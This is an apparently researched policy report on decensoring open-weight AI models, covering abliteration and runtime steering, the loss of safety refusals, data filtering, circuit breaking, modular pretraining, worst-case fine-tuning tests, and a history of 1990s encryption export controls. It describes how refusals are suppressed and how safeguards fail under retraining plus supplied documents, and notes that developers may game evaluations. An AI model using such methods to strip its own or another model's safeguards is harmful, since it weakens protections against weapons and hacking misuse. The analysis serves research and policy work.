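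### What a good score can hide

A score of 99% on JailbreakBench is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the test covers many kinds of misuse. A model could keep refusing to write fraudulent emails but become more likely to explain how to grow a pathogen. Suppose ten of a test's 100 prompts concern weapons and the altered model refuses all ten. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 26%. A tester would need about 300 refusals in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and a determined user would rephrase them or split them into parts.

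Small tests have already misled people in this field. When Frank tried eight pairs of questions on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, the model appeared to refuse questions sensitive to the Chinese government 88 percentage points more often than matching questions about Western countries. With 32 pairs, the gap was nine points.

The political score can also mislead, because a developer can replace refusals with propaganda. In Frank's tests, Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. Yet an AI judge gave the newer models the highest possible score for pro-government slant. The exact scores are not very reliable, because the test used only 16 questions and, in a related exercise, a human rater agreed with the same judge on only 14 of the 43 answers it had labelled evasive.

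Selectivity also depends on sorting the prompts correctly into political and dangerous ones. Yadav and colleagues tried to find a general way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. They wrote 3,600 openly political prompts, then replaced each with a neutral question about whether the model could discuss the same topics. They counted a refusal to answer the neutral question as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B refused 32.5% of the original prompts but only 0.9% of the neutral ones. For a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the figures were 25.8% and 11.8%.

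This is a sensible way to detect a model that avoids a whole subject. But the neutral wording removes any harmful instruction along with the political intent, so a drop in refusals can't show which one the model was reacting to. The headline censorship rate of 26.7% that Yadav and colleagues report for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B is also unreliable, because it excludes the 87% of the model's answers to the neutral questions that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up about 3% of all its answers.

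Changing the country in a request, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids the problem with the neutral wording. Frank suggests that the wording of refused prompts is another clue. The Chinese models that refused tended to do so even when asked plainly what happened at Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocatively worded prompts. Refusing a topic however politely the user asks looks more like censorship than caution.

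### Permanent alterations

In all the selective results so far, researchers adjusted the models while the models were running. The operator can turn off such an adjustment, and anyone who downloads the original weights gets the original refusals. A permanent edit is included in every copy of the altered weights, and its effects may differ from those of a temporary adjustment. Since modifiers usually publish altered weights, policymakers most need evidence about permanent edits.

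Perplexity's R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 are two such edits of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *R1dacted* tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts and found none of the censorship patterns seen in the original. Two AI judges scored its answers at about 42% and about 38% for factual accuracy, so removing the censorship did not guarantee correct answers. The prompts tested political censorship, not responses to dangerous requests.

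It would be hard to measure how much safety R1 1776 lost, because the original model had so little. Researchers at Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 and it blocked none of them, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later version, *DeepSeek R1 0528*, likewise describes R1 as less aligned than other models, with lower scores on safety tests. If the original model blocks nothing on a test, that test can't reveal a loss of safeguards, even if an edit removed all of them. Testers need to start with a model that has safeguards to find out whether decensoring weakens them.

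Microsoft also wanted to reduce harmful answers, so it trained its version on material that included 350,000 safety examples in several languages, according to the hosting service OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page. Microsoft's model card, *MAI DS R1*, describes one test with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocked, and another with 320 queries from a standard set of harmful requests. The second set includes chemical and biological threats and cybercrime, so it is more relevant here than a test of general misconduct.

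According to OpenRouter's summary, MAI-DS-R1 gave more satisfactory answers than R1 1776 on the blocked subjects and produced less harmful content. These are Microsoft's own results, and an outside comparison of both altered models would carry more weight. If they are right, a modifier can remove political refusals and add safety refusals in the same project. This would help even where an edit can't preserve the original safeguards, because the modifier could train new ones afterwards.

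Abliteration can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with abliterated versions from a single publisher. Every week for 18 weeks, each of the four models predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions across the four models.

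Predicting weekly share prices had two advantages as a test. The unaltered models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Hardly anyone can predict weekly share prices, so a consistent difference between two models that had seen the same evidence would reflect a change in inclination rather than skill.

The abliterated models predicted a market rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This gap appeared both when the market rose and when it fell. The abliterated Gemma's stated confidence was very slightly lower than the original's, while the abliterated Qwen's was clearly higher. Neither abliterated model predicted the market better than its original.

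Fafuła predicted the optimism before collecting the data, which makes that finding more credible than the others. A second advance prediction, about how often the models would report low confidence, failed. The experiment also covered only one task, in Polish, and one publisher's abliterated models, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The finding still gives a business a reason to avoid abliteration, even if it doesn't care about safety refusals. A company that only wanted its model to discuss Taiwan might end up with one that judges loan applications differently.

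### How much depends on the modifier

How many safety refusals remain depends heavily on the modifier's choices. Eight versions of one approach left the same Qwen model refusing anywhere from 81% to 99% of harmful requests, and Microsoft added safety training where Perplexity concentrated on censorship and reasoning. But a modifier who means to keep the refusals can still lose them. The approach that left the large model refusing 99% of harmful requests left one of the small models refusing only 55%, and even a careful modifier would have discovered this only by testing.

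The clearest evidence that political censorship can be removed without also removing safety refusals therefore comes from one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which researchers changed only while it was running and evaluated on one general safety test. Microsoft reports a similar result for a permanently altered version of R1. Frank's measurements make such separation plausible in several small models. These experiments don't establish whether it holds in the largest current models, or for requests that involve mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, where even a small loss of refusals could matter.

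Selective methods don't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards. Cyberey and Evans call their technique "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship", and say that a dissident could use it to read banned political material and a criminal could use it to produce phishing messages. But the evidence weakens the excuse that a modifier had to remove a model's safeguards to decensor it. For at least some models, a modifier can try to keep the safeguards and can test the result before publishing it.

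## Can dangerous knowledge be left out, so that removing refusals matters less?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, though the evidence that this works is better for biology than for hacking. Where it works, a model with all its refusals removed would answer dangerous questions but could reveal little dangerous information. It would then matter less if a historian used a crude edit to make the model discuss Tiananmen and the edit also removed its safety refusals.

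Researchers have tried filtering the training data, confining hazardous knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can withhold, and training models so that their safeguards are hard to undo.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one model on all the data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

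The filter used a list of key terms that an AI model drew up from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

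O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or reasoning.

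O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they scored 50% on the full test, so even the unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge. The experiment therefore can't show how much knowledge a filter would keep out of a model that would otherwise have a great deal.

The results of later retraining matter more for decensoring. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the same biology documents that had supplied the key terms (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia text instead did not increase their knowledge of hazardous biology.

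Perplexity decensored DeepSeek-R1 by training it further on political questions and answers, which presumably contain no more weapons biology than Wikipedia does. If the result holds for large models, a modifier could decensor a filtered model the same way without restoring the knowledge that was filtered out. Abliteration should be even safer in this respect, since suppressing refusals adds no facts. However, manipulating the filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, though it didn't work on the harder version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the manipulation taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests without recovering any biology.

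Filtering does not work for every kind of harm. Two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. For example, a model can write a threatening letter without having trained on any rare document. Refusals remain the main model-level safeguard against that sort of misuse, and a crude decensoring edit would still remove them.

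A censor could also filter training data, since the method can remove political history as well as dangerous knowledge. If a developer filtered out every account of the June 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the model would still lack that knowledge after its refusals were removed, and whoever modified it would have to teach it the history. The Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues tested had learned many of the facts they suppressed, so Alibaba evidently had not filtered those facts out.

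### What a user can put back

A model can use information that was missing from its training if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract along with each question. The filtered models answered well. A user with the weights could supply the missing information in the same way, from a folder of papers or through a search tool.

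O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model's uplift (the help it adds to what the person could get without it) may be small. This argument is strong when a paper states the solution, but weaker when the model can search for a hundred papers, compare them and identify which method failed. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested in large models how much missing knowledge of a subject hampers a model with a search tool. They expect it to matter somewhat, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do.

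Retraining can also restore missing knowledge, and 10,000 steps is a high barrier only compared with earlier safeguards. The retraining text was about 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the models' original training data, and each attempt took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands.

The harder part may be finding the text to retrain the model on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only harmless stand-ins. O'Brien and colleagues think a collection of dangerous material could be harder to assemble because it would take more expertise. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this would be much of an obstacle. The difficulty would probably stop a lone amateur but not a government. Only one person has to succeed, because once somebody uploads a retrained model, everyone else can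 download it.

### Training safeguards to resist tampering

Other methods start with a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge and try to block access to it. One of the strongest is circuit breaking. The developer collects examples of harmful and harmless text, then trains the model in a way that scrambles its internal processing of the harmful text but preserves its processing of the harmless text.

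In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking held up about as well as filtering on an unaltered model, but the protection quickly wore off when they retrained the model, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking is therefore poorly suited to a policy that permits decensoring, because someone who retrained a model only to get honest answers about Chinese history could destroy the safeguard without training it on anything about weapons.

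Researchers who develop similar methods often report that their safeguards survived thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The more resistant safeguards tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest running the safeguard training for longer, or during pretraining, but acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to how deeply knowledge can be removed after a model has learned it.

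Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with it resisted answering hazardous biology questions even when given the abstract. A filtered model that also had circuit breaking withstood a wider range of attacks than models with only one of the two. But no model held up when it was both retrained and given documents, which a determined modifier can easily do.

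They also tried teaching the models false biology by mixing documents with deliberate errors into the training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and retraining the filtered models on such documents often raised their scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering deprives everyone of the knowledge, including people working on vaccines. It also depends on labelling the data correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling is expensive at scale. They also warn that larger models learn more from fewer examples, so even a little mislabelled material could give a model a dangerous capability.

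*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method intended to solve both problems. The company AE Studio collaborated with Anthropic on the method, and Anthropic's Amodei cites it as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

Before training, the developer adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology modules to predict the next words. The training then adjusts mostly the virology modules, and sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in those modules, and deleting them removes most of it. During training on general text, the developer occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works properly with or without it.

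A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories. The developer would have to delete the module from the published file rather than just switching it off, because anyone who downloaded the file could switch it back on.

Roland and colleagues tested the idea on an 800-million-parameter model, which they trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge stayed hard to restore when they retrained the model on hazardous text. When they used a different method to remove knowledge from a finished model, retraining restored most of the ability.

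With four modules, GRAM lets a developer produce 16 versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, GRAM also isolated hazardous knowledge better than filtering did, because the relevant module could still absorb much of the unlabelled text.

The experiments measured how well a model predicts text on a subject. A model that predicts virology papers badly probably knows less virology, but the experiments did not test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module set them further back relative to a complete model of the same size. But absolute ability matters to an attacker, and the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

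GRAM is also a long way from use. Roland and colleagues say that how to make such a model follow instructions, as any commercial model must, is still an open question. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually direct measurement of what removing data achieves in a model near the frontier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. As the company scaled up that training, the model became steadily better at exploiting security flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights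 and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The Kimi K3 score comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

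| Model | Tasks solved | Gain over Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 57.5 points |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 48 points |

Removing the data reduced the model's gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about 17%. It also doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but this matters less than it sounds, because an attacker can often choose among several flaws and needs only one to work.

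The small effect has at least two possible explanations. Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and changed only later training, so whatever K3 had already learned about security stayed in the model. Most of the gain may also have come from general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because both versions of K3.1 Pro started from the same model and trained heavily on code.

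General programming skill is probably a large part of hacking ability. Looking for a flaw to fix is much the same work as looking for one to exploit. A model can also learn by trial and error on ordinary coding tasks, without reading anything about hacking. Weapons biology seems to depend more on particular facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a filter can find many of those documents. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. They list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and give the example of offensive hacking and defensive security.

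The numbers make the contrast between biology and cybersecurity look clearer than it is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a model knew facts, while Moonshot tested whether it could complete a job. If a biology test required planning and troubleshooting a long experiment, general scientific skill might make up for some of the missing facts. GRAM's success with cybersecurity text does not show that dangerous cybersecurity skills can be left out, since a model could be bad at predicting security articles and still be good at finding bugs.

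*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company does not claim to have made the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Defenders do benefit, but the comparison leaves out the closed models' system-level safeguards, which a criminal can avoid by downloading K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's standard also permits the release of increasingly capable hacking models as closed models improve.

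Refusals still matter for hacking, even when a developer leaves out the obvious training data. Someone who removed the political censorship from K3.1 Pro with a crude edit could also unlock most of the hacking skill that Moonshot tried to limit.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI's researchers took a different approach with gpt-oss by trying, before release, to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions in which the model had to break into practice systems. The browser let them test the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering, where retraining and outside documents together defeated every safeguard.

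Both altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after retraining with the company's advanced methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

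This is better evidence than a refusal score because it estimates what a capable attacker could get from the model after removing its safeguards. But it has the same weakness as Moonshot's comparison, which is that a developer can always argue that its model adds only a little to what is already available, and a series of such releases could add a lot. The low result also doesn't show that filtering worked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. Developers rarely disclose what they filtered or how much, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering seemed to work in one project and not in another.

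As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining before release. Governments have since tested at least one frontier open-weight model before its weights came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of whether a model could turn a known flaw into a complete, working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3.1 Pro followed three months later, so a result for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

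A regulator could combine these methods to find out whether decensoring a model would be dangerous. The table lists changes that testers could make to a model before measuring its dangerous capabilities.

| Change before testing | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Suppress refusals in general | What anyone could get from the model after a crude decensoring edit |
| Retrain on accurate political answers | Whether careful decensoring weakens other safeguards |
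| Retrain on specialist hazardous text, within a stated budget | How much effort it takes to restore missing knowledge |
| Add documents and a search tool | Whether the model can use what it never learned |
| Combine retraining with documents | Whether several safeguards fail together |

The regulator could also ask for a comparison like Moonshot's, with and without the removed data, to show whether a developer's filter had any effect. Each result needs a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine or an open-weight model that is already public.

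No standard procedure for such tests exists yet. Casper and colleagues warn that developers therefore have a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards, and that results vary with the details of the attack. A regulator can treat a successful attack as proof of danger, but should treat a failed one as evidence only about attackers with similar skill and resources, since a different attack might succeed.

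A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, when fixing the problem could mean starting again. Few companies would willingly do that with a finished model ready to publish. A regulator would have a better chance of changing the outcome if it saw the filter's results on smaller trial models before the full run, although those results can't show for certain how the full-sized model will behave.

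## What happened when governments tried to control encryption?

Governments have faced a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A bank can protect payments with the same program a criminal uses to hide from the police. During the 1990s the US government tried a series of rules meant to give honest users good protection while letting its agencies read the messages of criminals and foreign adversaries. The rules slowed the spread of strong encryption for some years, but none reliably separated good uses from bad, and one was still weakening ordinary web connections in 2015.

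### Licensing encryption as a weapon

Until late 1996, US law treated most strong encryption as a munition. The State Department kept it on the same list as missiles and ammunition, and companies needed a licence to export it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council review ordered by Congress, gives two reasons for the controls. They stopped potential adversaries from learning how American security products worked, and they helped US intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so access depended on which side of the border a person was on.

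The Council found that this had worked reasonably well for hardware. Software was harder to control, because people could send a program abroad without taking it through customs.

The best-known example is PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote it, and in June 1991 it appeared on the internet, where people abroad could copy it. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone and declined to give their reasons. Decius (1996), in *NRC crypto breifing*, recorded that at a briefing on the Council's report that November, someone in the audience complained about the failure to prosecute Zimmermann when PGP was "military strength, and it's out there".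 At most, a conviction might have deterred the next programmer, since it would not have retrieved any copies.

Officials also had trouble deciding what counted as a munition. In 1994 they ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs for several strong ciphers. When Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked about the same programs on a diskette, they told him it was a "defense article" and needed a licence, even though a foreign reader could type the programs in from the book. Karn appealed, and his case was one of several about whether computer code counts as speech.

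Law-abiding exporters bore much of the burden. According to the Council, a licensing decision could take months or years, while a company and its foreign customer might agree on a sale in days or weeks.

### Weaker keys for foreign customers

Companies could export encryption more easily if they made it weak enough, usually by shortening the key. A conventional key is a string of bits, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible string. A 40-bit key, a common export limit, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys available in American browsers had about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

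Web browsers and servers use a method called RSA to agree on a key. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers whose product is a much larger number. Export rules limited that larger number to 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits.

According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), these key sizes were supposed to be breakable only by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency. A foreign shopper's credit card would then be safe from thieves but not from American intelligence. This depended on the NSA continuing to have far more computing power than anyone else.

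Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. In *Attack of the week*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2015) describes how they could get round the weak checks on who downloaded the American version of a browser, write the encryption themselves or use free foreign software. The American company RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption software because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

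Meanwhile, some Americans got weaker protection than the law allowed. The Council found that many software companies weakened the products they sold at home as well because they wanted to sell abroad. The limit was therefore hardest on people who used ordinary software as it came, since a foreign spy service had a strong reason to look for better protection and could find it.

### A spare key for investigators

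In 1993 the US government proposed to let everyone have strong encryption, provided that investigators could get the keys. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a device would encrypt each conversation with a strong cipher, but first send a copy of the conversation's key, locked with a second key that the government knew. A wiretapper with the second key could unlock the first and decrypt the conversation, however strong the cipher was.

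The best-known version was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen in alone, and investigators would need legal authority to obtain both halves. This approach, called key escrow, was cleverer than the export rules in that it separated lawful wiretaps from unlawful ones without requiring anyone to predict which users were criminals.

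The Clipper chip had an obvious gap, because using it was "strictly voluntary" for the private sector, as NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, stressed. A criminal who knew about the spare key could buy something else. NIST also called the technology the only one that offered both very secure communication and lawful wiretaps. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that two people could defeat the escrow feature and use the system to hold conversations that investigators could not unscramble, according to a news story that Koontz (1994) sent to a mailing list. NIST replied that the technology still met its basic design goal. The government made the standard official, but few people outside government bought the chip.

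Closing the gap would have meant banning encryption without escrow, which the National Research Council thought largely unenforceable. Millions of people already used products with no spare key, and they could download more from websites abroad. Someone could also encrypt a message themselves before passing it to an approved device, so that investigators who used the escrowed key would find only more scrambled text. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed data can look much the same.

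The Council also objected to the secrecy of the design. The government had classified Clipper's cipher, so it could be used only in hardware, because a skilled opponent can work out any cipher from the software that runs it, and outside experts could not check it for faults. The Council did not object to escrow that customers chose for themselves. A company might well want a spare key in case an employee lost one, but it would have to weigh that against the risk that whoever held the spare keys might leak them.

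### The 1996 report and the move to the Commerce Department

The Council accepted that encryption had serious drawbacks, since it could hide terrorists' plans for a bombing as easily as a company's trade secrets. But it argued that it was misleading to set privacy against security, because encryption also prevents crime. Encryption protects businesses from industrial spies and helps keep intruders out of banks and power grids. The Council concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the harm.

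The National Research Council recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government should gradually relax export controls but not abolish them. The Council thought that strong encryption would inevitably spread in the long run, since the basic knowledge was public and a company could add encryption to a product within several months to a year. But export controls could still delay that spread, and government could influence what form it took. The Council's report also proposed laws penalising the criminal use of encryption rather than the technology itself, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

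Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see secret material. They concluded that the secret details mattered in particular operations but were not essential to deciding general policy, so Congress could debate it in public. This offers some reassurance to anyone asked to accept a rule based on evidence they can't see, although the other three members and the public had to take the thirteen at their word.

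On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved encryption without a specific military purpose from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The White House (1996) explained in a memorandum that more people were using encryption legitimately to protect their privacy and that the market for it mattered to the American economy. It also warned that international criminals could use encryption in ways that threatened Americans' safety.

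The government kept controlling encryption exports after the change of department. The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) rejected the argument that a control is pointless once foreigners can buy something similar elsewhere. Commerce officials could consider foreign products but did not have to grant a licence because of them. In December the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect and imposed new controls. For two years companies could export somewhat stronger encryption, with 56-bit keys, if they committed to building products that let investigators recover the keys. The government was now using export permission to promote a form of escrow that customers had not wanted to buy.

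### What the 2000 rules gave up and what they kept

That attempt did not last long either. In September 1999 the government announced a new approach, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) turned it into rules the following January. The rules let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review.

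| What someone wanted to export | What the January 2000 rules required |
|---|---|
| Published source code | Notice to the Bureau by the time of export, but no review |
| Widely sold retail products | A technical review, after which any customer could buy them, including governments |
| Other finished products, to private customers | A technical review |
| Other finished products, to foreign governments | A licence |
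| Anything to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Existing restrictions continued |

The rules for published source code are the closest precedent for open-weight models. Source code is the form of a program that people write and can easily change. A programmer who wanted to publish encryption source code only had to email the Bureau its web address or a copy. People who later downloaded and used the code did not have to notify anyone. Foreign companies could build products from it without an American review, and the original programmer could help them.

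The Bureau also addressed the worry that someone in Iran might download source code posted openly online. Under the new rules, posting the code did not count as knowingly making a prohibited export, and the programmer did not have to screen downloads. The other prohibitions still applied to sending the code directly to a customer in an embargoed country.

The Bureau kept its limits on end-users mainly where an exporter had a customer. A company that sells a system to a foreign government signs a contract and probably provides support, which gives officials a transaction to license. A programmer who posts code publicly doesn't know who reads it, and the Bureau mostly gave up controlling what strangers did with such code.

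The government relaxed the rules further later in 2000, when it stopped distinguishing between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the same agency under a new name, let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review.

### How export-grade encryption outlived the export rules

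In the 1990s, American web servers had to communicate with both domestic browsers that used strong encryption and foreign ones that export rules restricted to weak encryption. The engineers who designed SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, therefore let each browser and server negotiate the strongest encryption they both supported. Many servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" options after the rules changed, even though almost no one needed them.

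In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could change the browser's request to one for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, and a bug in many browsers made them accept it even though they had requested stronger encryption. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the connection.

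The researchers broke several such keys, each in about seven and a half hours and for $104 of rented computing, although twenty years earlier the government had supposed that only the NSA could break them. An attacker would not have to pay that for every victim, because a common type of server created one weak key when it started and reused it until it restarted.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that on 3 March, 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade keys. The share later fell to 6.5% as operators switched the option off. Green lists the websites of the NSA, the White House and the FBI's crime-reporting service among the vulnerable ones.

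Later that year, Adrian and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam. It affected Diffie-Hellman, another method by which a browser and server agree on a secret key, and it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, whereas FREAK had relied on a browser bug. Breaking a 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exchange is slow, but most of the work depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. After a week of preparation for each of two common primes, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and 92% of those used one of the two primes.

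These figures measure how many sites an attacker could have reached. Neither group counted people whom criminals had robbed or spied on this way, so the damage may have been small. Engineers also deserve some of the blame, since they had 15 years to remove options that the law no longer required. But those options existed because of the export rules, which were meant to weaken encryption for foreigners and ended up weakening the government's own websites too.

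### The UK's order to Apple

The idea behind key escrow has returned in Britain, this time without a special chip. Apple normally keeps the keys to much of what customers store on iCloud, its online storage service, which lets it hand over readable data when the law requires. A feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps most of those keys only on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data they protect or give the police a readable copy.

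The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. For almost two years, the government would not say whether the order existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, confirmed that it did on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government had argued that even confirming the notice would harm national security, and that the judges rejected this argument.

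The government's case is much like the one for Clipper. A spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple also disputes whether British law lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the order interferes with privacy only as much as its aim requires.

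In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British customers. New users can't turn it on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off. The order was meant to help investigators read the data of a few suspects, but its visible result so far is weaker protection for everyone in Britain who wanted the feature. Britain narrowed its demand to UK users after its earlier attempt failed in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

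Martin cites a 2018 essay by technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who expected the details of any access scheme to become public but did not think criminals would simply switch to another service once they knew. They may be right about many criminals, because plenty of people use whatever their phone provides. The 1990s export limits also had their strongest effect on people who used whatever they were given. The argument is weaker for a hostile intelligence service or a well-organised gang, which can pay someone to find an alternative.

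Apple could withdraw a feature from a whole country because it runs iCloud, but Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP from anyone. An order like Britain's could likewise work against a closed model or a host, but it would not affect a copy of the weights on somebody's own computer.

### Restricting attacks instead of weakening protection

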